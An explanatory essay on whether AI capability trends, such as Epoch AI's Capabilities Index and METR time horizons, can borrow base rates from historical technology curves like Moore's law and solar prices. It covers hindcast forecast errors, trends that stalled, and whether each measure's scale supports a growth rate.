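# Do AI Capability Measures Behave Like Historical Technology Performance Curves?

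## The question and the series it compares

A performance curve shows how a technology's cost or performance changes over time or with cumulative production. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The costs of solar panels, computer memory and many other technologies also fell by roughly the same percentage each year for decades. Researchers now draw such curves for artificial intelligence, using test scores, the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, prices and the computing power used in training. If these AI series resemble the older ones closely enough, the older ones can supply base rates for how reliable such trends are.

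The question usually arises when someone, such as an investor or a civil servant, sees a chart of AI progress over time on a logarithmic scale, with the points close to a straight line. Extending the line is easy and gives a forecast for 2030. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, set one such chart beside Moore's law and asked what it would mean if the AI curve also kept climbing. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), forecasters have reason to extend these lines because similar methods have done reasonably well in neighbouring fields, as with Moore's law. But trends become famous partly by lasting, so Moore's law gives little idea of how often trends last unless it is considered alongside trends that failed.

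### Exponential growth, logarithmic axes and the logistic curve

A quantity changes exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. For example, a price that falls by 20% a year goes from $100 to $80, then to $64, and reaches about $11 after ten years, halving roughly every 3.1 years. A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. Its value at time t is x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/T), where x₀ is the starting value and T is the doubling time.

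Two observations are enough to calculate the doubling time, T. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* puts the count per microprocessor at 2,308 in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. The count grew by a factor of about 25 million, or 24.6 doublings, and dividing 50 years by 24.6 gives a doubling time of 2.03 years. The same arithmetic would give a doubling time for any two rising numbers, whatever happened between them, so checking whether growth was exponential requires the points in between.

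On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A straight line therefore means a constant growth rate, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains. Values that double each year (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) form a straight line, while values that rise by one each year (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) form a curve that flattens. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, drew his own graph this way in 1965 and used it to look ten years ahead from only a handful of data points, which put him in much the same position as someone looking at an AI chart now.

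Small differences in slope become large differences when a trend is extrapolated. A short, noisy series might fit a doubling time of either six or eight months, but over four years the first gives 256-fold growth and the second 64-fold.

Many quantities cannot grow exponentially for long because they have a ceiling. The most common model for these is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between a floor and a ceiling that is steepest halfway. On a logistic curve running from 0% to 100%, the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow exponentially, so the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, follows a straight line. The table below shows an invented test on which the score starts at 1% and the odds of a correct answer double every year. The second column shows plain yearly doubling for comparison.

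| Year | Plain doubling | Logistic score | Odds of a correct answer | Log-odds (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9% | 4 to 99 | −3.21 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9% | 16 to 99 | −1.82 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3% | 64 to 99 | −0.44 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1% | 256 to 99 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2% | 1,024 to 99 | 2.34 |

For the first four years the logistic score and the exponential are hard to tell apart, and a little noise would hide the difference. By year six they have separated, although the underlying process has not slowed, since the log-odds still rise by 1.39 every two years. Log-odds also make progress near the ceiling look larger. Going from 50% to 90% adds 2.20 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 99% adds 2.40, even though it is a gain of only nine percentage points.

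### The historical series

Dollars per watt is the price of a solar panel divided by the power it can deliver. The series in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) runs from 1975 to 2024 and covers the panel alone, without installation. It joins three sources, switching in 2004 and again in 2010, and from 2010 onwards it relies on prices for panels sold in Europe. The prices are adjusted for inflation and given in 2024 dollars, while Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2026) uses 2025 dollars. Changing the base year multiplies every price by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the rate of decline.

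Transistors per chip is a simple count, but it depends on which chip is chosen. Where several microprocessors came out in one year, Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) uses the one with the most transistors, while the organisation's short article on the same data describes the figure as an average. The maximum and the average can grow at different rates. AI charts raise the same issue, since many of them track only the best system available at each date.

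In 1965 Moore described a doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his prediction to a doubling every two years, according to Visual Capitalist. Accounts of Moore's law that seem to contradict each other are often based on his statements from different years.

### The AI series

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and an AI model's score is the percentage it completes correctly. The maximum score is 100%, but the effective minimum may be above 0%, since guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. Once the best models all score near 100%, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes them.

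Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because benchmarks saturate. The index gives each model a single score, estimated from 41 benchmarks. When the same models have been tested on two benchmarks, their results show which one is harder, and a chain of such comparisons can connect an old, easy benchmark to a new one on which no early model was tested. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. It is a form of item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the answers.

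The most prominent measure for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with software tools, is the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and run the agent on the same tasks. They then fit a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

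An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent does not necessarily work for two hours itself, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the horizon as "the longest task that the model can complete", which is not quite accurate, since the agent does not reliably complete tasks of that length and may well complete some longer ones.

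Chess and Go programs are usually rated on the Elo scale, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* classes as a paired-comparison system. An Elo rating measures playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected scores against each other. Under the usual formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available game points, whether the ratings are 1,200 and 1,000 or 3,200 and 3,000.

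Price per token is the AI series that most resembles dollars per watt for solar panels. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and developers typically quote prices per million tokens. Unlike a watt, which is the same from any panel, a token from a weak model is a poor substitute for one from a strong model, so a price series means little unless it tracks a fixed level of performance.

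Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like transistor count, it is a count with a true zero. Unlike the other AI measures, it describes what developers put in, so forecasting a future model's abilities from it also requires knowing how compute relates to performance.

### When a base rate transfers

A base rate is how often, or by how much, something happened across a set of comparable past cases. In an invented example, 40 technologies each improved at a steady rate for ten years, and 30 of them then stayed within a factor of two of that trend for five more. The base rate for staying that close would be 75%. Someone with a new ten-year series could start from a 75% chance that it will do the same, before considering anything particular to it.

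Project planners have turned this reasoning into a procedure, reference class forecasting, mainly to correct over-optimistic budgets and schedules. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the first step as finding a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the planned project. It also retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about a team planning a school curriculum, in which a colleague challenged the team's expert to recall as many similar projects as possible as they had been at a comparable stage. For a performance curve, this would mean comparing a young AI series with the early years of older technologies, including those whose early promise faded.

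Applied to AI, the requirement comes down to a comparable unit, a similar process behind the trend, and enough observations.

The unit has to mean the same thing along the whole series, as transistors and watts do. A time horizon is given in minutes and hours, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the plotted value is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity. It can change when the tasks or the fitting procedure change, whereas the number of transistors on a 1971 chip doesn't depend on the statistical method. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. The ECI is even further from a physical unit. Nguyen and Fithian observe that it has no outside anchor such as human working time, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

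People can disagree about how similar the process must be. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) argues that reference class forecasting does not apply to a nuclear plant whose design differs radically from past designs. By that strict standard, the record of solar panels would be barely relevant to language models. But a class of past technologies is already a mixture. Chips and solar panels improved for different reasons, and even for a single technology the data may fit either a constant rate of improvement per year (as in Moore's law) or a constant rate per doubling of cumulative production (Wright's law). If trends persisted about equally well across such a mixture, the details of the mechanism would matter less.

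The more useful test is probably whether AI series differ from historical ones in ways that affect whether their trends continue. Some AI measures have a ceiling at 100%. In others, growth depends on developers spending more on each new model, and budgets can stop growing while engineers are still finding improvements.

*Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, advises that 20 to 30 past projects are typically enough to get started, and that more are better. This is a rule of thumb for construction and may not suit technologies. The AI series must also be long enough to show its trend.

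AI capability series are often not independent. The ECI is built from benchmark scores, and many of the same models appear on every chart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reasonably argues that independent trend lines can corroborate one another, but a trend shared by three overlapping AI series is considerably weaker evidence than the same trend in three separate technologies.

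The historical record can still be useful when a series falls short on one of these counts. The final step in the Muskrat Falls procedure is to ask whether the case is more or less risky than its class and adjust the estimate accordingly. For an AI trend, that would often mean keeping the historical starting point and widening the range around it. If the unit does not support a growth rate, however, there is no estimate to adjust.

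### The order of the checks

The checks are easiest to do in a fixed order, because a failure at one stage can make the later ones pointless. The first check is of the historical record, covering which technologies it contains, how well simple rules would have forecast them, and how large the errors became as forecasts reached further ahead. The second is of the AI measure's scale. Doubling has a clear meaning for dollars and arithmetic operations but not for Elo points, so an Elo rating has no meaningful doubling time, however closely the data fit a line. Percentages, time horizons, ratings, prices and compute each need to be interpreted separately.

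It is only worth asking which curve a short series supports after that, because an exponential and a logistic curve can look alike for a long time. The forecaster then has to choose whether to extend a measure of what AI systems can do or a measure of the resources behind them. Estimating the odds that the trend will continue comes last, because they depend on the historical errors and on every earlier choice.

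## What the records of past technologies show

A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) and 82 cents in 2013. Over roughly the same period, nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) start from these three histories and the sceptical question of how anyone can know that solar won't become more expensive and coal cheaper over the next twenty years.

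They used hindcasting, which means choosing many dates in the past, extending the trend seen up to each date, and comparing the forecast with what followed. This produces a distribution of errors, showing how far off a simple extrapolation tends to be after a given number of years. It doesn't produce a percentage of trends that lasted, which would need an arbitrary definition of "lasted".

### The cost series and the hindcasts

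Most of the data came from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute by searching published literature. Series were included mainly because they were available. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 series of cost or price per unit, covering chemicals, energy, computer hardware, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. They then dropped 13 series that did not show a statistically significant fall in cost at the 10% level, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and refined sugar, which left 53.

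Of the 53 series in the collection, 39 are for chemicals, plastics and metals, and only four are for hardware. Many of the chemical series stop at about the same date because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. More than half of the 53 series cover 15 years or fewer.

Forecasters usually fit Moore's law by drawing a straight line through the logarithm of cost. Each year's departure from the line is then a one-off that leaves no trace. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

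y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, n(t) is a random shock, and K, the volatility, is the typical size of the shocks. If a shortage of raw material pushes a price up by 20%, the straight-line model predicts that the price will return to its old path, while the random walk predicts that it will resume falling at the old rate from the new, higher level. Shocks therefore accumulate in the random walk, so uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

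To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond took the last observed log cost and added the estimated drift once for every year ahead. The estimated drift is the average of the last m yearly changes, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by m. The years in between affect the estimate of volatility but not the drift. Farmer and Lafond set m at five, so each forecast used only six years of data. They forecast every later year in the series, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This gave 8,212 possible forecasts, of which 6,391 were within the 20-year limit they chose for their main results.

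Those totals make the evidence look larger than it is. A series of T years yields (T−6)(T−5)/2 forecasts, so long series dominate. The 79-year series for American milk accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts, about a third. Only six of the 53 series are long enough to test any forecast more than 20 years ahead. Forecasts from neighbouring years also overlap, so their errors are correlated. To account for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated many artificial datasets with the same structure as the real one. They also found that giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall pattern.

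### How the errors grow

If the model is right, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is:

E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The error is the difference between the actual and the forecast log cost, and K is the volatility estimated from the same m changes as the drift. Dividing the error by K puts milk and transistors on a common scale, so their errors can be pooled. The term τ comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast date, and the term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the length of the record, error in the drift matters more than future shocks. The fraction in front adjusts for the added error from estimating K, which shrinks as m grows.

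With five yearly changes, the expected squared error ten years ahead is 2 × (10 + 20) = 60, so the typical error is the square root of 60, or about 7.7 times the yearly volatility. With 20 yearly changes, it is 4.1 times. The hindcasts also improved as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window, up to the 16 changes they used in their main comparison. This is some evidence that drifts were fairly stable, because older data would have made the forecasts worse if drifts had changed a great deal over time.

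The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to autocorrelation, meaning that a shock in one direction tends to be followed by another in the same direction the next year. They added a parameter, θ, for the share of each shock that carries over. A value of 0.63 fits the observed errors well across all 20 forecast lengths, while averaging the estimates from individual series gives only 0.25. They chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, so part of the good fit is built in, but one value might not have fit all 20 forecast lengths.

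The table below applies both versions to a hypothetical technology with 20 observed yearly changes and a volatility of 0.10. A factor of 1.5 means the actual cost would typically fall between the forecast divided by 1.5 and the forecast multiplied by 1.5.

| Years ahead | Future shocks (τ) | Uncertain drift (τ²/m) | Typical error, plain formula | Typical error, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | factor of 1.11 | factor of 1.11 |
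| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | factor of 1.30 | factor of 1.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | factor of 1.51 | factor of 1.73 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | factor of 1.95 | factor of 2.47 |

If this technology's drift were −0.10, the forecast for year ten would be 37% of today's cost, and about two outcomes in three would lie between 21% and 64%, a wide range but entirely below today's cost. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that the price of solar modules would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013, based on a drift of −0.10, a higher volatility of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes.

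The direction of the errors is less clear. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few series extend that far. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a 2021 comparison of six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than either expert forecasts or models based on past data predicted. Six technologies from one sector are limited evidence, but they are a reason not to routinely adjust long extrapolations toward slower progress.

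### Fast technologies are also erratic

The 53 technologies improved at very different speeds. A drift in logarithms is close to a percentage change only when it is small, so DNA sequencing's drift of −0.84 means that its cost fell by 57% a year, not 84%. The last column of the table gives the volatility expected from the drift alone, based on a line that Farmer and Lafond fitted across all the technologies.

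| Technology | Years of data | Drift per year | Fall in cost per year | Volatility | Volatility expected from drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 57% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | −0.58 | 44% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 39% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | −0.02 | 2% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
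| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The fitted line is K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the improvement rate, where the rate is the drift with its sign reversed. The line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility (R² = 0.87). A few very fast-improving technologies strongly influence a fit like this, and on logarithmic axes, where they count for less, R² is 0.73. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect the relationship. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement magnifies fluctuations.

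A steep trend is no safer to extend than a gentle one. For a technology improving at 0.5 a year, the line gives a volatility of 0.40, which means costs would rise in about one year out of ten. Transistors improved much more steadily than their speed would suggest, so Moore's law is an unusually smooth example of a technology trend.

### Time or cumulative production

A random walk with drift is a version of the time-trend model, which predicts progress from the passage of time alone. The main alternative is Wright's law, or the experience curve, in which cost depends on cumulative production. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast six such rules on 62 technologies. The other four were an experience curve with a year's delay, a rule based on annual production alone, and two combinations of these rules.

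The experience curve forecast best, with the time trend close behind. A rule combining time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Across the pool of technologies, the square root of the logarithmic error grew steadily by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate.

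Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, explained in 1979 why two such different rules could perform alike. Suppose cost falls exponentially at rate a, and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r. Each doubling of production then takes the same time, and so brings the same percentage fall in cost. Cost is therefore proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −a/r, which is an experience curve. For solar modules, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a = 0.121 and r = 0.318, so a/r is 0.38. Estimating the experience curve directly also gives 0.38, which means cost fell by about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production.

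Lafond and colleagues compared the experience curve with the time trend again on 51 technologies, nearly all of them from Farmer and Lafond's 53. The experience curve did only slightly better, even though they gave it the production figures for the years it was forecasting. They explain that cumulative production adds up everything made so far, which smooths out good and bad years, so its growth is very close to a steady exponential. Telling the two models apart would require technologies whose production growth changed sharply, and the database has few.

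Other researchers disagree about which model is more reliable. According to Lafond and colleagues, a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth found the experience curve vastly superior. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, favor time trends. They found steady exponential improvement even in fields where patenting, one of their measures of effort, had not grown exponentially. They suggest that experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory, while time trends may suit the long series of different designs that make up a technology.

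The choice between the experience curve and the time trend hardly matters for a forecast that assumes business as usual. It matters a great deal if production is about to speed up or slow down, because only the experience curve then predicts a change in the rate of improvement. It would also matter to anyone hoping to lower a cost by producing more, but neither set of hindcasts establishes that production causes the fall in cost.

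### Performance instead of cost

Most AI measures describe what a system can do, so series of technical performance are a closer match than series of cost. Magee and colleagues assembled such series for 28 fields of technology. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, later published the data with two more fields added. The units are mostly an output divided by something engineers want to save:

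| Technology | Unit | Years covered | Improvement rate per year (log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 0.031 |
| Combustion engines | watts per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 0.057 |
| Batteries | watt-hours per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 0.070 |
| Passenger aircraft | passengers × miles per hour | 1926–1975 | 0.122 |
| Magnetic storage | megabits per cubic centimetre | 1970–2003 | 0.319 |
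| Microprocessors | transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 0.363 |
| Optical fibre links | kilobits per second × kilometres per million dollars | 1988–2002 | 0.651 |

Some of the units, like the one for optical fibre, include dollars, so the measures don't fully separate performance from cost. Exponential curves fit well throughout, with R² between 0.73 and 0.99. This supports the view that steady exponential improvement is common outside computing and outside price data. The rates differ about twentyfold between electric motors and optical fibre.

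The fits look somewhat better than they should, though. Triulzi and Magee calculated each rate from record-breaking values only, so declines are left out and a technology that stalls adds no new points. Several series are also very sparse, and those for fuel cells and 3D printing have five observations each. The aircraft series fits an exponential with an R² of 0.98, but it ends in 1975 and doesn't cover later development.

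In *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, Woo and Magee (2017) compared adoption with technical improvement for 18 products, including cars, washing machines and personal computers. Adoption followed an S-shaped curve, but the underlying technologies did not improve more slowly in its later stages, contrary to the common worry that improvement must slow once a product has reached most of its buyers. The study measured adoption speed only up to the point where half of the potential users had the product, so it does not show what happens in a fully saturated market.

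### Which technologies enter the record

Dropping the 13 series without significant improvement is reasonable in a study of technologies that improve, but it is a problem for estimating a base rate, because Farmer and Lafond tested each whole series, including the years they then forecast. Someone forecasting in 1970 could not have known which technologies to remove because their progress was about to fade. The 13 are a fifth of the original 66. Some were too short to pass almost any test, but others, such as nuclear electricity, had clearly become more expensive.

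The data had also been filtered before Farmer and Lafond saw it. Lafond and colleagues admit that their dataset probably has "a strong sample bias", since its examples come from the literature on experience curves, and researchers have little reason to publish a curve for something that never became cheaper. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated their analysis on random halves of the data, so no small group of technologies drives the findings. But this test can't detect a bias that all 53 technologies share.

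Fast-improving technologies seem more likely to have had their progress recorded. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorted all US patents into 1,757 fields and used the patents to estimate how fast each field improves. It put more than 60% of the fields below 12.5% a year, according to the think tank ITIF (2020). Only 12 of Triulzi and Magee's 30 measured technologies, or 40%, are that slow. The comparison is rough, because estimates from patents can be far off for a single field. For electronic computation, the patent estimate is 1.02 a year, while the performance data give 0.33.

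Units cause a different kind of error. Farmer and Lafond call finding unchanging units a "ubiquitous problem". Their database includes television sets, which improved so much that a late set is barely the same product as an early one. Even a kilowatt-hour of electricity has changed, as power stations became cleaner and safer at some expense. Farmer and Lafond argue that better units would probably have made the forecasts more accurate, so the forecast errors overstate how unpredictable technology is. Selection makes the errors understate it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

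The data also contain structural breaks, where a trend changes direction or speed. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but the hindcasts spanned them, so the resulting errors are already part of the base rate. They conclude that the breaks were not large or frequent enough to ruin the forecasts. But the method can't be used to predict when a break will occur. The cost of building coal-fired power plants, which is not among the 53 series, fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980.

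### Trends that stopped

Halts look much more common in records of physical performance. AI Impacts, a research group that looks to past technologies for clues about AI, examined 11 series in *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), including land speed, bridge spans and the efficiency of steam power plants. It counted 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which averaged 21 years. The record for light intensity rose by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years because of lasers, then did not rise for 19 years. The record altitude for a crewed flight has not risen since 1970.

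AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, without a statistical test, and took its series from an older book and its own project on sudden technological jumps, so the averages are not representative. Even so, the averages are hard to reconcile with the random walk. For a technology with a drift of −0.5, a volatility of 0.40 and 20 recorded yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond's formula, with autocorrelation included, gives a less than 1% chance of no net progress over the next 20 years.

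Growth in the airspeed record sped up before it stopped. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* gives an average gain of 16 miles per hour a year up to the mid-1950s. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, an experimental British jet, raised the record by as much as the earlier trend would have in 19 years. From then until 1965 the record rose by 129 miles per hour a year, eight times the old rate. The last entry is from 1976, and Wikipedia's *List of flight airspeed records* names the SR-71 Blackbird, an American reconnaissance aircraft, as the current holder among crewed jets with air-breathing engines. If the 1956–1965 trend had continued, the record would be almost 7,900 miles per hour above its 1965 level by 2026.

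The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale ratifies the official records, but AI Impacts took its data from Wikipedia's list and did not verify it. The yearly averages could therefore be somewhat off, although a few wrong entries would not account for half a century without a new record.

AI Impacts suggests several general reasons why progress stops, including physical limits, exhausted designs, price changes, regulation and the transfer of research effort to other goals. Several of these probably affect speed records more than costs. Engineers can lower a cost through cheaper materials, larger factories or a different design, but a speed record advances only if someone pays for a faster aircraft and flies it under the official rules. Many charts of AI capability resemble the airspeed record because they plot the best result so far, regardless of cost. For those charts, forecast errors measured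 on cost data probably understate the chance of a long halt.

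## Checking whether a scale supports a growth rate

Farmer and Lafond measured their forecast errors in the logarithm of cost. This works because money has a true zero, so $50 is half of $100 and is still half when both are converted into yen. Some AI measures have no true zero, and a growth rate calculated from them may only reflect how someone chose to number the scale.

One can check a growth-rate claim by listing the other numberings that would have been equally legitimate, restating the claim in each, and seeing whether it stays true. If it doesn't, the claim was only about the numbering. This method comes from psychology. In the 1930s, a British committee of 19 members began a seven-year debate over whether anyone could measure human sensations such as loudness, and they never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of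 measurement, which differ in how much one can change the numbers without making them less useful.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Suppose the temperature is 10°C at dawn, 15°C in mid-morning and 25°C in the afternoon. In Fahrenheit, these are 50, 59 and 77. On both scales, the afternoon is warmer than the dawn, and the later rise is twice the earlier one (10 degrees against 5, or 18 against 9). But the afternoon reading is 2.5 times the dawn reading in Celsius and 1.54 times in Fahrenheit, so calling the afternoon 2.5 times as warm is meaningless. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, and on that scale the afternoon is about 5% warmer than the dawn.

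| Scale | Harmless changes to the numbers | Example | Claim about AI it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | "Model B is better than model A" |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Celsius | "Progress was faster this year than last" |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Kelvin, dollars, minutes | "It doubles every year" |

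An interval scale also supports ordinal claims, and a ratio scale supports ordinal, interval and ratio claims. According to Stevens, a scale is not a ratio scale if its values would be just as useful with a constant added to each. If they would be just as useful squared or cubed, it is not an interval scale either.

A doubling time is meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles every year, but adding 100 to each value gives 101, 102, 104, 108, which grows by about 1%, then 2%, then 4%. The yearly gains of 1, 2 and 4 still double, so an interval scale can show that gains are doubling, but not that the level is. For this reason, Stevens reserved logarithms for ratio scales. A straight line on a logarithmic axis is evidence of exponential growth only if the scale has a true zero.

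You can't tell from the numbers alone which type a scale is. Narens (1981) notes that anyone who assumes a type is also making empirical assumptions about the thing measured. Stevens conceded that psychologists often got useful results by averaging ordinal scores, even though his own rules didn't allow it, and he asked only for caution about the conclusions.

### How the ECI is built

Epoch AI calculates the ECI with a formula that predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

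score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is the ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The curve is logistic, so the log-odds of the score equal a(C − D). A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can distinguish. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35.

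Epoch AI's software starts with only the scores and searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together reproduce them most closely. It doesn't use release dates or training compute. The original version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and the formula estimates the rest. The current version also estimates a range of plausible values for each model. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling carry little information.

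Item response theory normally uses answers to individual questions, whereas the ECI uses each benchmark's average score. So splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

C and D enter the formula only as a difference, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score. Dividing them all by ten and multiplying the slopes by ten also leaves the scores unchanged. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch AI has to choose them.

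The original version set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 2.65. Epoch AI now stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5, with the same performance as before, scores 150.

The table below shows three OpenAI models on four scales. The first row gives the original scores. The second converts them to the current anchors, using the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose original score was 1.81. The third sets GPT-4 at 0 and GPT-5 at 100. The fourth uses a formula from the same paper, e^(3.69C − 4.58), to convert capability (C) into an approximate time horizon in minutes.

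| Numbering | GPT-4 (2023) | o1 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) | Rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPT-4-to-o1 gain ÷ o1-to-GPT-5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.60 | 2.28 | 2.65 | 66% | 1.8 |
| Current anchors | 125.0 | 141.2 | 150.0 | 20% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 at 0, GPT-5 at 100 | 0 | 64.8 | 100 | undefined | 1.8 |
| Exponential (minutes) | 3.8 | 46 | 181 | 4,700% | 0.3 |

The percentage rise differs in every row, so it fails the test. The comparison of gains is the same in the first three rows, which differ only in zero point and unit. In the exponential row, the models stay in the same order, but the gain from o1 to GPT-5 becomes the larger. Which gain was larger therefore depends on whether the exponential numbering is as legitimate as the others.

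The arbitrary unit also limits comparisons between indices. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering have risen at about the same rate as the general ECI. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that this doesn't mean the underlying abilities improved equally fast, because the method scales both indices to the same level as the general one.

### Why the spacing depends on the curve

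The ECI would be an interval scale if its zero and unit were the only arbitrary choices, but the spacing between models also depends on the link function, the curve that converts a difference between capability and difficulty into a score. Epoch AI uses the logistic curve, on which score increases from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% represent nearly equal gains in capability. On an alternative link function, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the same score increases represent capability gains of 23, 15 and 7 units.

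The benchmark data don't settle which is better, because the logistic curve and the cut-off line fitted about equally well in Epoch AI's paper, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868. Gregory Lewis (2026) cites this comparison in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He considers the problem relatively minor, because swapping one curve for another on every benchmark would shift individual models' scores without changing the overall picture much. Even replacing each model's ECI with its rank leaves a similar picture, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97.

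Lewis is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its difficulty and slope. If each benchmark could have its own shape, one could stretch the upper part of the capability scale, stretch the curves of the hard benchmarks to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The data would then determine only the order of the models, making the ECI an ordinal scale. There is no obvious reason for chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks to share one shape. Simulations could help to answer the separate question of how much realistic differences in shape would bend the ECI's trend.

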